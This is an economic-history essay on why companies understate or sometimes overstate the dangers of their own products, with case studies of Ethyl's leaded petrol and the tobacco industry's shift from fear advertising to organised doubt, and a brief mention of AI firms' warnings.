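# When industries overstate rather than understate the dangers of their own products

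## Why a company might play its dangers down, or play them up

Companies that sell hazardous products have usually denied or minimized the hazard. Cigarette makers are the best-known case. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a study of the tobacco industry's dealings with science, they spent large sums on research claiming that tobacco does not cause cancer, although internal documents later exposed by whistleblowers and lawsuits show that they knew smoking was dangerous. In 2014 the makers of Marlboro and Camel seemed to do the reverse when they put long warnings on their electronic cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid instead of burning tobacco. No American law required them to print any warning. The text on one brand, Altria's MarkTen, ran to 116 words, according to the Reuters reporter Martinne Geller. That is much longer than the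 warning on an American pack of ordinary cigarettes, which most scientists consider more harmful.

A danger claim is any public statement by a seller about how harmful its own product or trade is or could become. The claim is an understatement if it is weaker than the evidence supports and an overstatement if it is stronger. Overstatement is harder to recognise because people tend to believe a seller who speaks against its own goods. Lawyers call such a remark a statement against interest, and it carries weight because it hurts the speaker. But a warning can leave the seller no worse off overall, as economists explained in the 1970s and 1980s. AI companies now face suspicion of overstatement, since several of them warn that their own products could become very dangerous and ask governments for rules.

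### The ordinary motive

A seller who admits a danger loses customers, hands evidence to people who may sue, and gives regulators a reason to act. Playing the danger down postpones all of this, and a few years' delay can be worth a great deal even if the truth eventually comes out. *The science of spin*, an article on "manufactured doubt", gives as examples the National Football League on brain disease, drug companies on opioid addiction, and asbestos companies on mesothelioma, a cancer. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 sources and found eight corporate sectors that repeatedly tried to influence science, often to obscure harm or to oppose regulation. Because they were looking for companies that interfere with science, their count doesn't measure how often companies exaggerate, but it does show that understatement occurs in very different industries.

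### What a company can gain from a rule

The less familiar motive is a desire for regulation. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, attacked the assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He argued that industries try to use the state's power to compel, which no company has. They may ask for cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or help in fixing prices. Subsidies attract newcomers who take a share of the money, so an established company will usually prefer control over entry. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, had not admitted one new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Licensing, which bars people from practising a trade without official permission,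 is an especially strong barrier to entry because working without a licence is a crime.

Stigler's most telling example is the limits that every American state put on the size and weight of trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Heavy trucks damage roads, so the limits had a legitimate justification. But road wear cannot explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

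His statistics are weaker than his anecdotes. Stigler found that states with longer railway hauls, where trucks threatened the railways less, allowed heavier trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, object that such states may simply have had fewer people, so that heavy trucks put fewer people at risk. Stigler also tested, across eleven trades from barbers to lawyers, whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws sooner, but he called the results "not robust". His general claim, that industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, goes too far, because companies have fought many environmental and consumer laws and lost. The economist Sam Peltzman, who put the theory into mathematical form, later took a milder view, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. The case for suspecting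 some warnings requires only that a rule can improve safety and still favour large firms, as when the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective burdens a small innovator more than an established company.

Stigler wrote mostly about whole industries and trades. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) examines how a single large firm can gain at the expense of its smaller competitors. The paper contrasts raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to recover the money afterwards. A company that raises its rivals' costs takes no such loss. It gains even if every rival stays in business, because it can raise its price or market share as soon as their costs go up. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut rivals out and cost the company behind it almost nothing.

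They also worked out when this pays. Picture one large firm and many small ones. A rule benefits the large firm if, at its present output, the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. The price rise depends on how much the rule adds to the small firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit, and on how easily buyers and sellers adjust:

price rise = (rise in rivals' marginal cost) ÷ (1 + ε ÷ [(1 − σ) × ε′])

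Here σ is the large firm's market share, ε is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises one per cent, and ε′ is the percentage by which the small firms' output rises with the same price increase. Suppose the large firm has half the market, ε is 0.5 and ε′ is 1. The divisor is then 2, so a rule that adds $10 a unit to the small firms' costs raises the price by $5. The large firm profits as long as the rule adds less than $5 to its own average cost.

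Safety rules often burden small sellers more than large ones. Peter Huber, a critic of such rules, pointed out in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) that under licensing the applicant pays for the tests. If the tests for a pesticide cost $20 million, a manufacturer who expects to make $19 million from it will never apply, however safe it is. A company with large sales can spread the same cost over more of them. Huber also observed that Congress tends to require advance approval for new products but sets only general standards for old ones, so existing sellers avoid the approval process.

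In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations, and found that industry representatives were occasionally afraid it would succeed in abolishing a costly rule. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this by comparison with the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut their competitors for a day. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that bootleggers want to limit competition but not drinking, so their influence shows in the details of a rule, such as stricter limits for new plants than for existing ones. In one of Yandle's cases, the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to protect the spotted owl, while similar restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal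 forest to loggers. Timber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter profit was 81 per cent higher than a year earlier.

In most of Yandle's stories the moralist and the profiteer are different people, but a company that warns about its own product is both. The theory explains why a company might do this, but not whether its warning is correct. Drink did ruin people, for example, even though bootleggers profited from bans on its sale.

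### When a warning pays

Salop and Scheffman's formula assumes that buyers want the product as much as before. A warning usually puts some of them off, and a company has to set that loss against the gain from the rule. Let M be the profit pool, the total yearly profit of everyone who sells the product, and let s be the company's share of it. The warning shrinks the pool by a fraction d. The rule that follows lifts the company's share to s′ and costs it F to comply with. The warning pays if

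s′(1 − d)M − F > sM

The left side is the company's profit with the warning and the rule, and the right side is its profit without them. Solving for d gives the largest loss of business that the company can tolerate:

d < 1 − s/s′ − F/(s′M)

Suppose an industry earns $1,000 million and one company's share is 30 per cent, or $300 million. If warning of the product's dangers raises that share to 45 per cent but costs the company $50 million in compliance, the company gains as long as the warning shrinks the industry's earnings by less than about 22 per cent.

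| Fall in the profit pool (d) | Company's profit with warning and rule | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400m | +$100m |
| 10% | $355m | +$55m |
| 20% | $310m | +$10m |
| 30% | $265m | −$35m |

With a 10 per cent fall, the industry loses $100 million, but the company that issued the warning gains $55 million, so its competitors lose $155 million between them.

The same inequality also explains ordinary understatement. If no rule follows, or if the rule leaves market shares unchanged, s′ equals s and the warning can only lose the company money. A monopolist's share is already 100 per cent and cannot rise, so the condition becomes (1 − d)M − F > M, which is impossible when d and F are zero or more. This holds only if the monopolist feels secure. One that expects newcomers to cut its share to 70 per cent should set s at 70 per cent and, with the other figures unchanged, could tolerate a fall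 of up to 25 per cent to keep them out.

The rule may never be adopted, and if the company in the table thinks the odds are even, the loss it can tolerate falls from 22 per cent to about 13. The rule may also favour smaller firms, because legislators listen to them too. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, Stigler noted, the smallest refiners got 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8. But a warning can also help a company without any rule. Iyengar (2014), in *Big tobacco is ramming home message about the dangers of e-cigarettes*, reported that industry experts and critics saw the e-cigarette warnings as a legal safeguard or a way to improve the companies' image. For some products d might even be negative, since buyers may want a product more if they hear it is dangerously powerful.

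A warning can be profitable whether or not it is true. A company is tempted to exaggerate when a stronger claim would make a rule it wants more likely or stricter. But a stronger claim also frightens off more customers, so a company that cared only about profit would stop exaggerating once going further would cost more than it brought in.

### Claims that look like overstatement

People often describe as overstatement several kinds of conduct that work differently, and the evidence for one is not evidence for another.

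A company overstates its dangers when it tells the public that its product or trade is more harmful than the evidence supports. This is odd, because it puts the company's own sales at risk.

A company risks much less by overstating the danger of a rival's product, since the lost customers are mostly the rival's. Thomas Edison, whose company sold low-voltage direct current, wrote in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889) that he would like to prohibit alternating currents altogether, calling them "as unnecessary as they are dangerous".

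A company can also back regulation while telling the truth. Altria campaigned in the late 1990s for the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate cigarettes, when the harm from smoking was already well established. Steven Parrish, a former Altria executive, told Reuters in an interview carried by the Lincoln Daily News that there is nothing wrong with advocating to protect one's interests as long as one is honest. Such a company may still want the rule to keep out new competitors, but that motive does not settle whether the rule is a good one.

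Finally, a company can stress one hazard to draw attention away from another. Each sentence in the warning may be accurate even if the overall impression is false. Critics of the e-cigarette labels told Geller that smokers who read them might decide to keep smoking cigarettes. Robert Jackler, a Stanford professor who studies e-cigarette advertising, asked why a company that called nicotine very toxic on its e-cigarettes did not say so on its cigarettes.

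### Overstated compared with what?

To call a claim an overstatement one has to name the evidence that it exceeds, and there are three candidates.

A company's internal evidence is the best test of its honesty, and the cigarette makers failed that test. *Big tobacco says your e-cigarette may kill you* (Fitzsimons, 2015) reports that the heads of the largest firms told Congress in 1994 that they believed nicotine was not addictive. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes how research on the industry's own documents, first published in 1995, showed that the firms had known otherwise. Such documents tend to surface when injured people sue. Hardly anyone sues a company for exaggerating a danger, so records that would prove overstatement probably stay private more often.

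Anyone can compare a company's claims with independent evidence from the same period. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* dates the first major paper linking smoking to lung cancer to 1939 and a confirming article in a leading American medical journal to 1950. The cigarette companies were therefore contradicting published research when they set up a committee in 1954 to sow doubt. This comparison is less reliable for a new technology, because the seller may know more than any outsider. A warning that goes beyond everything published could still match what the company has seen in its own laboratory.

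Later evidence can show whether a company's warning was true, but a company can be wrong in good faith. Hindsight is also a poor test of probability estimates. If a seller puts the risk of disaster at one in ten and no disaster happens, the estimate may still have been sound. And if the warning led to a rule that prevented the harm, the record will look the same as if the danger had never existed. Public alarm doesn't help distinguish a prevented danger from one that never existed because, as Huber observed, people take strict regulation as a sign that a product must be especially dangerous.

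## How Ethyl Corporation defended leaded petrol

General Motors began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and for the next half-century the companies behind it told the public that it was safe, although physicians had known since Roman times that lead is a poison. The US government later brought an antitrust suit against DuPont, the chemical company that part-owned General Motors, and the suit revealed some of the companies' private papers. We can therefore compare what their executives told the public with what they told one another.

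### Why General Motors chose lead

In 1921 General Motors trailed Ford in sales and wanted more powerful engines, but ordinary petrol ignited too early in them, a problem known as knock. That December a team under Thomas Midgley, at the company's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped the knock for about a penny. Kovarik (2005) writes in *Ethyl* that the team had found other remedies, at least one of them technically better. Petrol with 10 to 20 per cent ethanol worked as well, and drivers in Europe and Latin America already used it. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that Midgley himself had driven a car on a 30 per cent ethanol blend to an engineers' meeting two months before the discovery.

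Ethanol's one real drawback was its cost. Midgley estimated that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, although Ford told a government adviser in 1925 that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents. Lead was cheap, and in 1923 Midgley calculated that the additive could capture a fifth of the petrol market at three cents a gallon, bringing in about $36 million a year. The company called the product "Ethyl" and left the word "lead" off the label.

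In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger in busy streets. The Surgeon General, who heads the service, asked the companies whether they had considered this. Midgley replied that they had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Without such data, he still predicted, perhaps sincerely, that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

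General Motors then paid the government's Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* traces the contract's revisions. In June 1924 General Motors gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. In August General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and Ethyl asked for the right to approve manuscripts as well. The Bureau agreed, and its officials avoided the word "lead" even in their letters to each other.

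### Bayway and the 1925 conference

In late October 1924, five of the 49 men making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of the press, although he had taken a long holiday in Florida about a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning. But DuPont engineers had visited the plant in September and found its precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential DuPont history that Kovarik quotes.

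The Bureau of Mines published the results of its animal tests the day after the fifth death, and described the danger of lead building up in the streets as "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading authority on lead, objected that the Bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect. Despite the Bureau's findings, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol.

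On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General gathered more than a hundred people from industry, labour and public health in Washington, and Ethyl suspended sales that month. The companies argued that lead saved fuel, that all progress carries risk and that the dead workers had been careless. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God". They also insisted that they had no substitute, which their own papers contradict. Midgley had described alcohol in an internal memo as "the fuel of the future". Four months after the conference Howard wrote to Charles Kettering, Midgley's superior, that petrol blended with benzene was "equal or superior" to leaded petrol in preventing knock. Benzene was later found to cause cancer, but ethanol was also available.

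Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate hazards in its plants, made the most important argument. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reproduces his speech, in which he promised that Ethyl would stop distribution at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but said that nobody should discard so useful a material "on the basis of opinion". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted the opposite rule, under which nobody could sell such a substance widely until its makers had proved it harmless.

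Kehoe's rule looked reasonable, and most of the public health experts agreed that a ban needed firm evidence of harm. But the rule strongly favoured the seller, who could keep selling during the decades it takes to prove slow poisoning and could pay for most of the research. Nriagu cites the historian Alan Loeb, who pointed out that Ethyl was safe either way. If lead proved harmless, the company had been right, and if not, the public had carried the risk while the evidence accumulated.

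Some experts also hid their doubts. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued at the conference that any poisoning would have shown up in 27 months of sales. Few people knew that he was a paid consultant to Ethyl. He had also written an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* vouching for the fuel's "complete safety". A week before the conference, he had privately agreed with a government scientist who wanted the public to stop using lead altogether, but he feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions.

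The conference asked for an independent committee, which had about seven months to report. The committee studied 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. It compared 77 chauffeurs and 57 garage workers who used leaded petrol with 36 chauffeurs and 21 garage workers who did not, and also examined 61 men from two factories with heavy lead dust. The drivers had used the fuel for two years at most. The doctors saw some damage to red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's use. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might still reveal chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many committee members thought the study "half baked".

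One committee member also estimated that city people would breathe air containing about 0.02 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of lead per cubic metre. He relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which had found only 30 per cent of the lead in the exhaust and assumed that the rest stayed in the engine. By the 1960s city air held more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, at least fifty times his estimate. Traffic had grown enormously by then, but lead does not disappear in an engine, and Kovarik regards the assumption as an obvious mistake.

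### Kehoe's laboratory

The Public Health Service never carried out the research the committee had asked for. Kehoe had advised that the industry should pay for it instead. Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont gave $130,000 to start a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, and Kehoe directed it while serving as Ethyl's medical director. The university paid him a dollar a year and the lead industry paid the rest of his salary. For about forty years, almost all American research on the health effects of leaded petrol came from Kehoe or others paid by the industry.

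Robert Kehoe first argued that lead occurs naturally in the body. At the Dayton plant, he found lead both in men who handled tetraethyl lead and in men who did not. Critics replied that the second group worked in the same contaminated building. Kehoe then found lead in people from a farming village outside Mexico City, but Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, notes that the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. Because both comparison groups had been exposed to lead, neither could show how much the body contains without contamination.

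He also argued that the body copes with lead. Volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts for months, sometimes years, until they excreted about as much as they took in. But this balance shows only that the amount in the body has stopped rising, not that it is harmless.

His last argument was that lead did no damage below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood for adults and 60 for children. These were the levels at which a doctor could see symptoms, so the definition excluded any damage too slight for an examination to reveal. Kehoe (1960) was still telling an audience, in *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, that lead in human tissues was "inevitable".

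Rivals that sold high-octane petrol without lead had the most to gain from warning the public about Ethyl's petrol. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl's petrol and declared it "entirely safe" for motorists and the public. By then at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained Ethyl's lead additive.

### Patterson's measurements and Needleman's teeth

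Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring traces of lead in minerals to work out the age of the Earth, but kept finding that lead from the air, his clothes and his chemicals had contaminated the samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep it out, then began to wonder what the same lead was doing to people.

Patterson could not examine an unpolluted person, so he estimated how much lead one would contain. Plants take up useful light metals such as calcium and keep out most of the heavier ones, and animals that eat the plants filter them again. He used the observed behaviour of calcium and barium, a heavier relative, to work out how much lead would pass from soil to plant to human body. *Lead Pollution*, his own later account, gives the answer as about 2 milligrams, against several hundred in the average American.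 He identified the source of the lead from its isotopes, which are forms of an element with different weights, mixed in proportions that vary from one ore to another. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary published in 1965, reports that air in Los Angeles, petrol in San Diego and snow on a remote Californian mountain all contained the same mixture. Prehistoric sediment on the nearby ocean floor contained a different one.

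Average blood lead was 0.25 parts per million, or about 25 micrograms per decilitre, and doctors recognised poisoning from about 50. Patterson concluded that the levels Kehoe called "normal" were merely typical. This refuted the claim that everyday levels were natural, but it did not prove that they were harmful. Patterson's statement that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult" was an inference from the gap between modern and natural levels, as he had not tested anyone's health.

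Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Visitors from Ethyl then offered Patterson research money, which he took as an attempt to buy him. Patterson lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him dismissed. Kehoe told a Senate committee in 1966 that there was "not the slightest evidence" that motorists or traffic policemen in Cincinnati breathed more lead than in 1937. Needleman points out that Kehoe's early samples came more often from industrial sites than his later ones did, which could have hidden an increase from traffic.

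Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, produced evidence that lead was harmful at everyday levels. Needleman and Gee's history is therefore partly the work of a party to the dispute. Blood tests mainly reflect recent exposure, while bones and teeth store lead for years, so Needleman collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 young schoolchildren, measured the lead in them and compared it with the children's intelligence and behaviour. His 1979 paper reported that children with more lead did worse, even after he allowed for differences such as family income and education. The average loss was about five IQ points.

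Industry representatives called a loss of five IQ points insignificant. It might be for one child, but a small drop in the average greatly changes the proportion of children with very low or very high scores. If IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 per cent of children score below 70. If the mean falls to 95, about 4.8 per cent do, and the proportion above 130 drops from about 2.3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

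A study like Needleman's cannot rule out every other difference between the families, and the industry's researchers pressed that objection. In 1982 one of them accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and in 1991 a federal inquiry followed a suggestion from a law firm that represented Ethyl. Both cases ended in his favour. A later analysis that pooled seven groups of children also linked a rise in blood lead from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, far below any threshold Kehoe had proposed, to a loss of about six IQ points.

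### General Motors changes sides

The move away from leaded petrol began nine years before Needleman's paper. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut three exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent. General Motors planned to do this with catalytic converters, which use platinum in the exhaust pipe to break down the pollutants. Lead ruins the platinum, so the company announced that lead would have to be removed from petrol. It had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, after working on converters for at least four years. General Motors may have sold because it expected lead to disappear, but the order of events doesn't prove this.

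Ethyl's managers regarded this as a betrayal. General Motors's stated reason was that lead damaged the platinum in catalytic converters, not that it harmed people. Medical officers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that lead would return if somebody invented a converter that tolerated it. They pressed for a separate rule on health grounds, and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all petrol in stages. Opponents claimed in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. The industry was still playing down the danger of its product, but it now exaggerated the consequences of removing it.

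Ethyl had promised in 1925 to stop selling its lead additive as soon as anyone showed it was a hazard, but when the EPA limited lead in petrol, Ethyl and DuPont sued. In 1974 a panel of judges struck down the limits as "arbitrary and capricious". The full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act was a precautionary law and that the agency could act before anyone had proved actual harm. This ended Kehoe's fifty-year-old rule that leaded petrol could stay on sale until someone proved it harmful.

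The average gallon of American petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. The limit was 0.5 grams by July 1985 and 0.1 from January 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead refiners used fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. American children's average blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000, according to Needleman and Gee. Manufacturers removed lead from food-can solder and household paint over the same period, so petrol does not explain the whole decline. But *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that national surveys found blood lead falling closely in step with the use of leaded fuel. Type Investigations (2000) cites an EPA estimate that as many as 5,000 Americans a year died of lead-related heart disease before the phase-out. In 2021 Algeria became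 the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for road vehicles.

### Why Ethyl had nothing to gain from a warning

A company that profits from warning about its own product usually does so because the warning leads to a rule that burdens its rivals. Ethyl, however, owned the patents on tetraethyl lead and had no competitors within that business. If we count every fuel that prevents knock as one market, Ethyl's share in the mid-1930s was roughly 70 per cent. Even if a rule had given it the other 30 per cent at no cost, Ethyl would have gained only if the warning reduced the market's profits by less than 30 per cent. Its critics wanted a ban, which would have taken away its whole share and sent its customers to sellers of ethanol and better-refined petrol.

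Ethyl's partners also had little reason to look for a safer additive. Needleman recalled that Jacobs of DuPont told him, late one night over wine, that the company would not spend $100 million on finding one because its economists expected petrol sales to level off or fall. This is an opponent's memory of a conversation, but it fits the company's incentives.

By 1970, General Motors no longer earned anything from lead, so it could condemn the additive without losing sales. Much of the cost of removing lead from petrol fell on others, including oil refiners, who had bought lead for decades instead of investing in better refining and now had to make that investment. What General Motors said about lead and platinum was true, so this was not overstatement.

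In the 1830s the British pottery owner Josiah Wedgwood, whose workers were suffering from lead poisoning, asked the government to extend its factory laws to the potteries. Needleman and Gee write that he was moved by the illness and worried about unfair competition from less scrupulous employers. Unlike Ethyl, he had many rivals, and a common rule would have made them pay for precautions too. The other pottery owners opposed him, and the potteries had no legal controls on lead until 1867.

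## Why cigarette makers went from denying harm to asking for regulation

Six large companies sold cigarettes in the United States, and until the mid-1950s they competed partly by making smokers worry about their health. Smokers already spoke of "coffin nails" and "smoker's cough". Old Gold promised "Not a cough in a carload" and asked "Why risk sore throats?" When Lucky Strike advertised cigarettes in the 1920s as a substitute for sweets, candy sellers replied that smoking would inflame the tonsils and "dry up your blood". By 1955 the companies had stopped advertising this way, and for the next four decades they jointly denied that anyone had proved smoking harmful. Then the largest of them, Philip Morris, asked for government regulation.

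### When brands competed on fear

In *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986), the economist John Calfee, who worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued that competition had made cigarette companies publicise the dangers of smoking until the FTC's own rules stopped them.

In 1950 the FTC ordered Reynolds, the maker of Camel, to stop claiming that its cigarettes were less harmful than others, because it held that no popular brand did appreciable harm to a healthy smoker. The same year, two careful studies found a strong link between smoking and lung cancer. The FTC's orders covered only existing brands, so companies could make health claims for new ones. Lorillard, which had 6 per cent of the market, launched Kent in 1952 with a filter that greatly reduced tar and nicotine, and its television advertisements showed the dark residue left by smoke. Philip Morris claimed that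 its brand "takes the fear out of smoking". Sales per person had risen almost continuously since 1931, but fell 3 per cent in 1953 and another 6 per cent in 1954.

*Business Week* asked why the companies kept using advertising that hurt their own trade. Calfee argued that it hurt the trade as a whole but could still help a small company. Two years of falling sales left the market about 9 per cent smaller. To sell as many cigarettes as before, a company with 6 per cent of the market had to take about 0.6 percentage points from rivals who held 94 per cent, while a company with 30 per cent had to take almost 3 points from rivals who held 70 per cent.

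The companies behaved as this arithmetic predicts. All four smaller companies used what the trade called fear advertising, while the two leaders, Reynolds and American Tobacco, did not. Brown & Williamson, the only company that concentrated on filter brands, was the only one whose sales grew in 1954. That autumn the FTC circulated industry-wide rules that forbade any mention of throats, lungs or doctors but allowed companies to advertise taste and pleasure. Advertisers complied within months, and sales recovered in 1955.

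Each company's advertisements hinted at the real danger of cigarettes in general while falsely implying that its own brand was an exception. Kent's advertisements, for example, promised "the greatest health protection in cigarette history". Smokers who believed such claims had a reason to switch brands rather than quit.

Lorillard also weakened the protection Kent offered without telling anyone. Kent yielded six times as much tar in 1955 as in 1952, and in 1957 the company abandoned the special filter. Calfee could blame the FTC, whose rules had by then removed the reward for making a low-tar cigarette by making it hard to advertise one. But smokers who had chosen Kent for its filter could not measure tar themselves, and *Consumer Reports* had published no ratings since 1953.

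Competition did more to lower tar and nicotine once outsiders measured them. In 1957 *Consumer Reports* and *Reader's Digest* revealed that most filter cigarettes delivered about as much tar as unfiltered ones. The smaller companies improved their brands and quoted the magazines' figures, and the larger companies improved theirs too. Average tar and nicotine fell by nearly 40 per cent by the end of 1959. Early in 1960 the FTC negotiated a "voluntary" ban on tar claims, and the decline almost stopped. When the agency lifted the ban in 1966, the industry's advertising body objected, and two of the smaller companies resigned from it. The dispute is good evidence for Calfee's view that the large companies preferred silence.

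Calfee wrote that lower tar had reduced lung cancer deaths roughly in proportion, but in 2001 the National Cancer Institute concluded that light and low-tar cigarettes had not reduced the risks of smoking. People who smoked them changed how they smoked to keep up their nicotine intake, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

He may also have overestimated how much advertising contributed to the fall in sales, because newspapers and magazines were full of the cancer findings in the same two years. The closest comparison is 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer and FTC rules kept the companies from exploiting the news. Sales per person fell by 3.5 per cent that year and recovered the next. Sales fell for longer in the 1950s, which suggests that fear advertising worsened the decline, although the cancer findings were also newer then.

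### The turn to denial

Fear advertising helped some companies at the expense of the trade, so they could all gain from a truce. In December 1953 the heads of the leading companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a joint response to the cancer research. They sought advice from John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that they would do better to fund science than to shun it, and that they should amplify the scientists who doubted the link with disease.

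On 4 January 1954 Philip Morris, Reynolds, Lorillard and others placed an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Smokers" in newspapers across the country. *The Alleged Racketeering Acts*, a list of charges from a later lawsuit, summarises their promises to safeguard smokers' health, support disinterested research and publish the results. They founded a committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to do the research.

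Lisa Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, uses the companies' own papers to describe how the committee's real purpose was public relations. Ernest Pepples, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, told his chairman so in 1978. He added that the research had since become useful for answering critics quickly and for finding scientists who might testify in court. From 1966 the industry's lawyers decided much of what the council paid for, and between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects". Lawyers also paid for studies of how genes, stress and low-protein diets affect health, which could supply other explanations for smokers' diseases.

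The companies could delay regulation without proving that cigarettes were safe. Scientists can work with some uncertainty, but legislators find it hard to act without agreement, so an industry can hold off regulation by keeping a question open, even if most of the evidence is against it. In a 1969 internal memo, a Brown & Williamson executive described doubt as the company's product, and Scientific American's *Doubt Is Their Product* (2005) adapted the phrase for its title. Kehoe had used the same approach when he insisted that critics of leaded petrol prove "an actual hazard".

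At first, the companies' public position was close to that of independent experts. In 1954 the American Cancer Society said only that the evidence justified a "suspicion" that smoking makes lung cancer more likely. Judge Gladys Kessler, who later heard the government's case against the industry, accepted in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964. But she also found that the companies had privately recognised the growing evidence by then, and that they had begun their joint campaign of denial in the 1950s in spite of it. The companies argued in court that they had meant their promises of 1954 and had kept them for decades.

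After 1964 the companies were contradicting outside experts as well as their own staff. They also denied that nicotine is addictive, because admitting it would have made lawsuits harder to defend. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, their trade association, the Tobacco Institute, warned in a memo that addiction was "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because nobody could defend smoking as a free choice if smokers were addicted.

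Lawyers also tried to limit what the companies knew, or at least what they wrote down. In 1986 J. K. Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, advised that its affiliate British American Tobacco stop producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and elsewhere that could help plaintiffs. If companies follow such advice, their files will understate what their staff suspect, so the companies probably knew at least as much as Kessler found.

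### Who wrote the reviews that found passive smoking harmless

By the 1980s the industry faced a new threat, because governments would have a reason to ban smoking in offices, restaurants and aeroplanes if it harmed people who had not chosen to smoke. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama linked lung cancer to other people's smoke. The industry objected that some people counted as non-smokers in such studies had smoked, an error called misclassification bias.

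Tobacco companies then created their own Japanese study to support the objection. According to Bero, a law firm managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it, but the published article named one author, an industry consultant, and acknowledged only "financial support". Years later, one of the original Japanese investigators, who had not known of the publication, went back to the data. He reported that the article had left out results that did not support misclassification bias, and that the full data changed its conclusion.

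In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking to find out which features went with the conclusion that it does no harm. The quality of the article, whether it was peer reviewed, which diseases it covered and when it appeared made no difference. Only the author's ties to the tobacco industry did. The odds of concluding that passive smoking does no harm were about 90 times higher for reviews by people with those ties.

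Sponsored studies tend to suit their sponsors, which researchers call the funding effect. A sponsor can bring this about without falsifying data, by choosing the question, helping to design the study or declining to publish the answer, and a careful reader of the finished article will notice none of this. The tobacco industry also got articles into print through conferences. Bero and colleagues compared 297 symposium articles on passive smoking with 100 journal articles. Of the symposium articles, 46 per cent agreed with the industry's position, compared with 20 per cent of the journal articles, and only 22 per cent disclosed who had paid for them.

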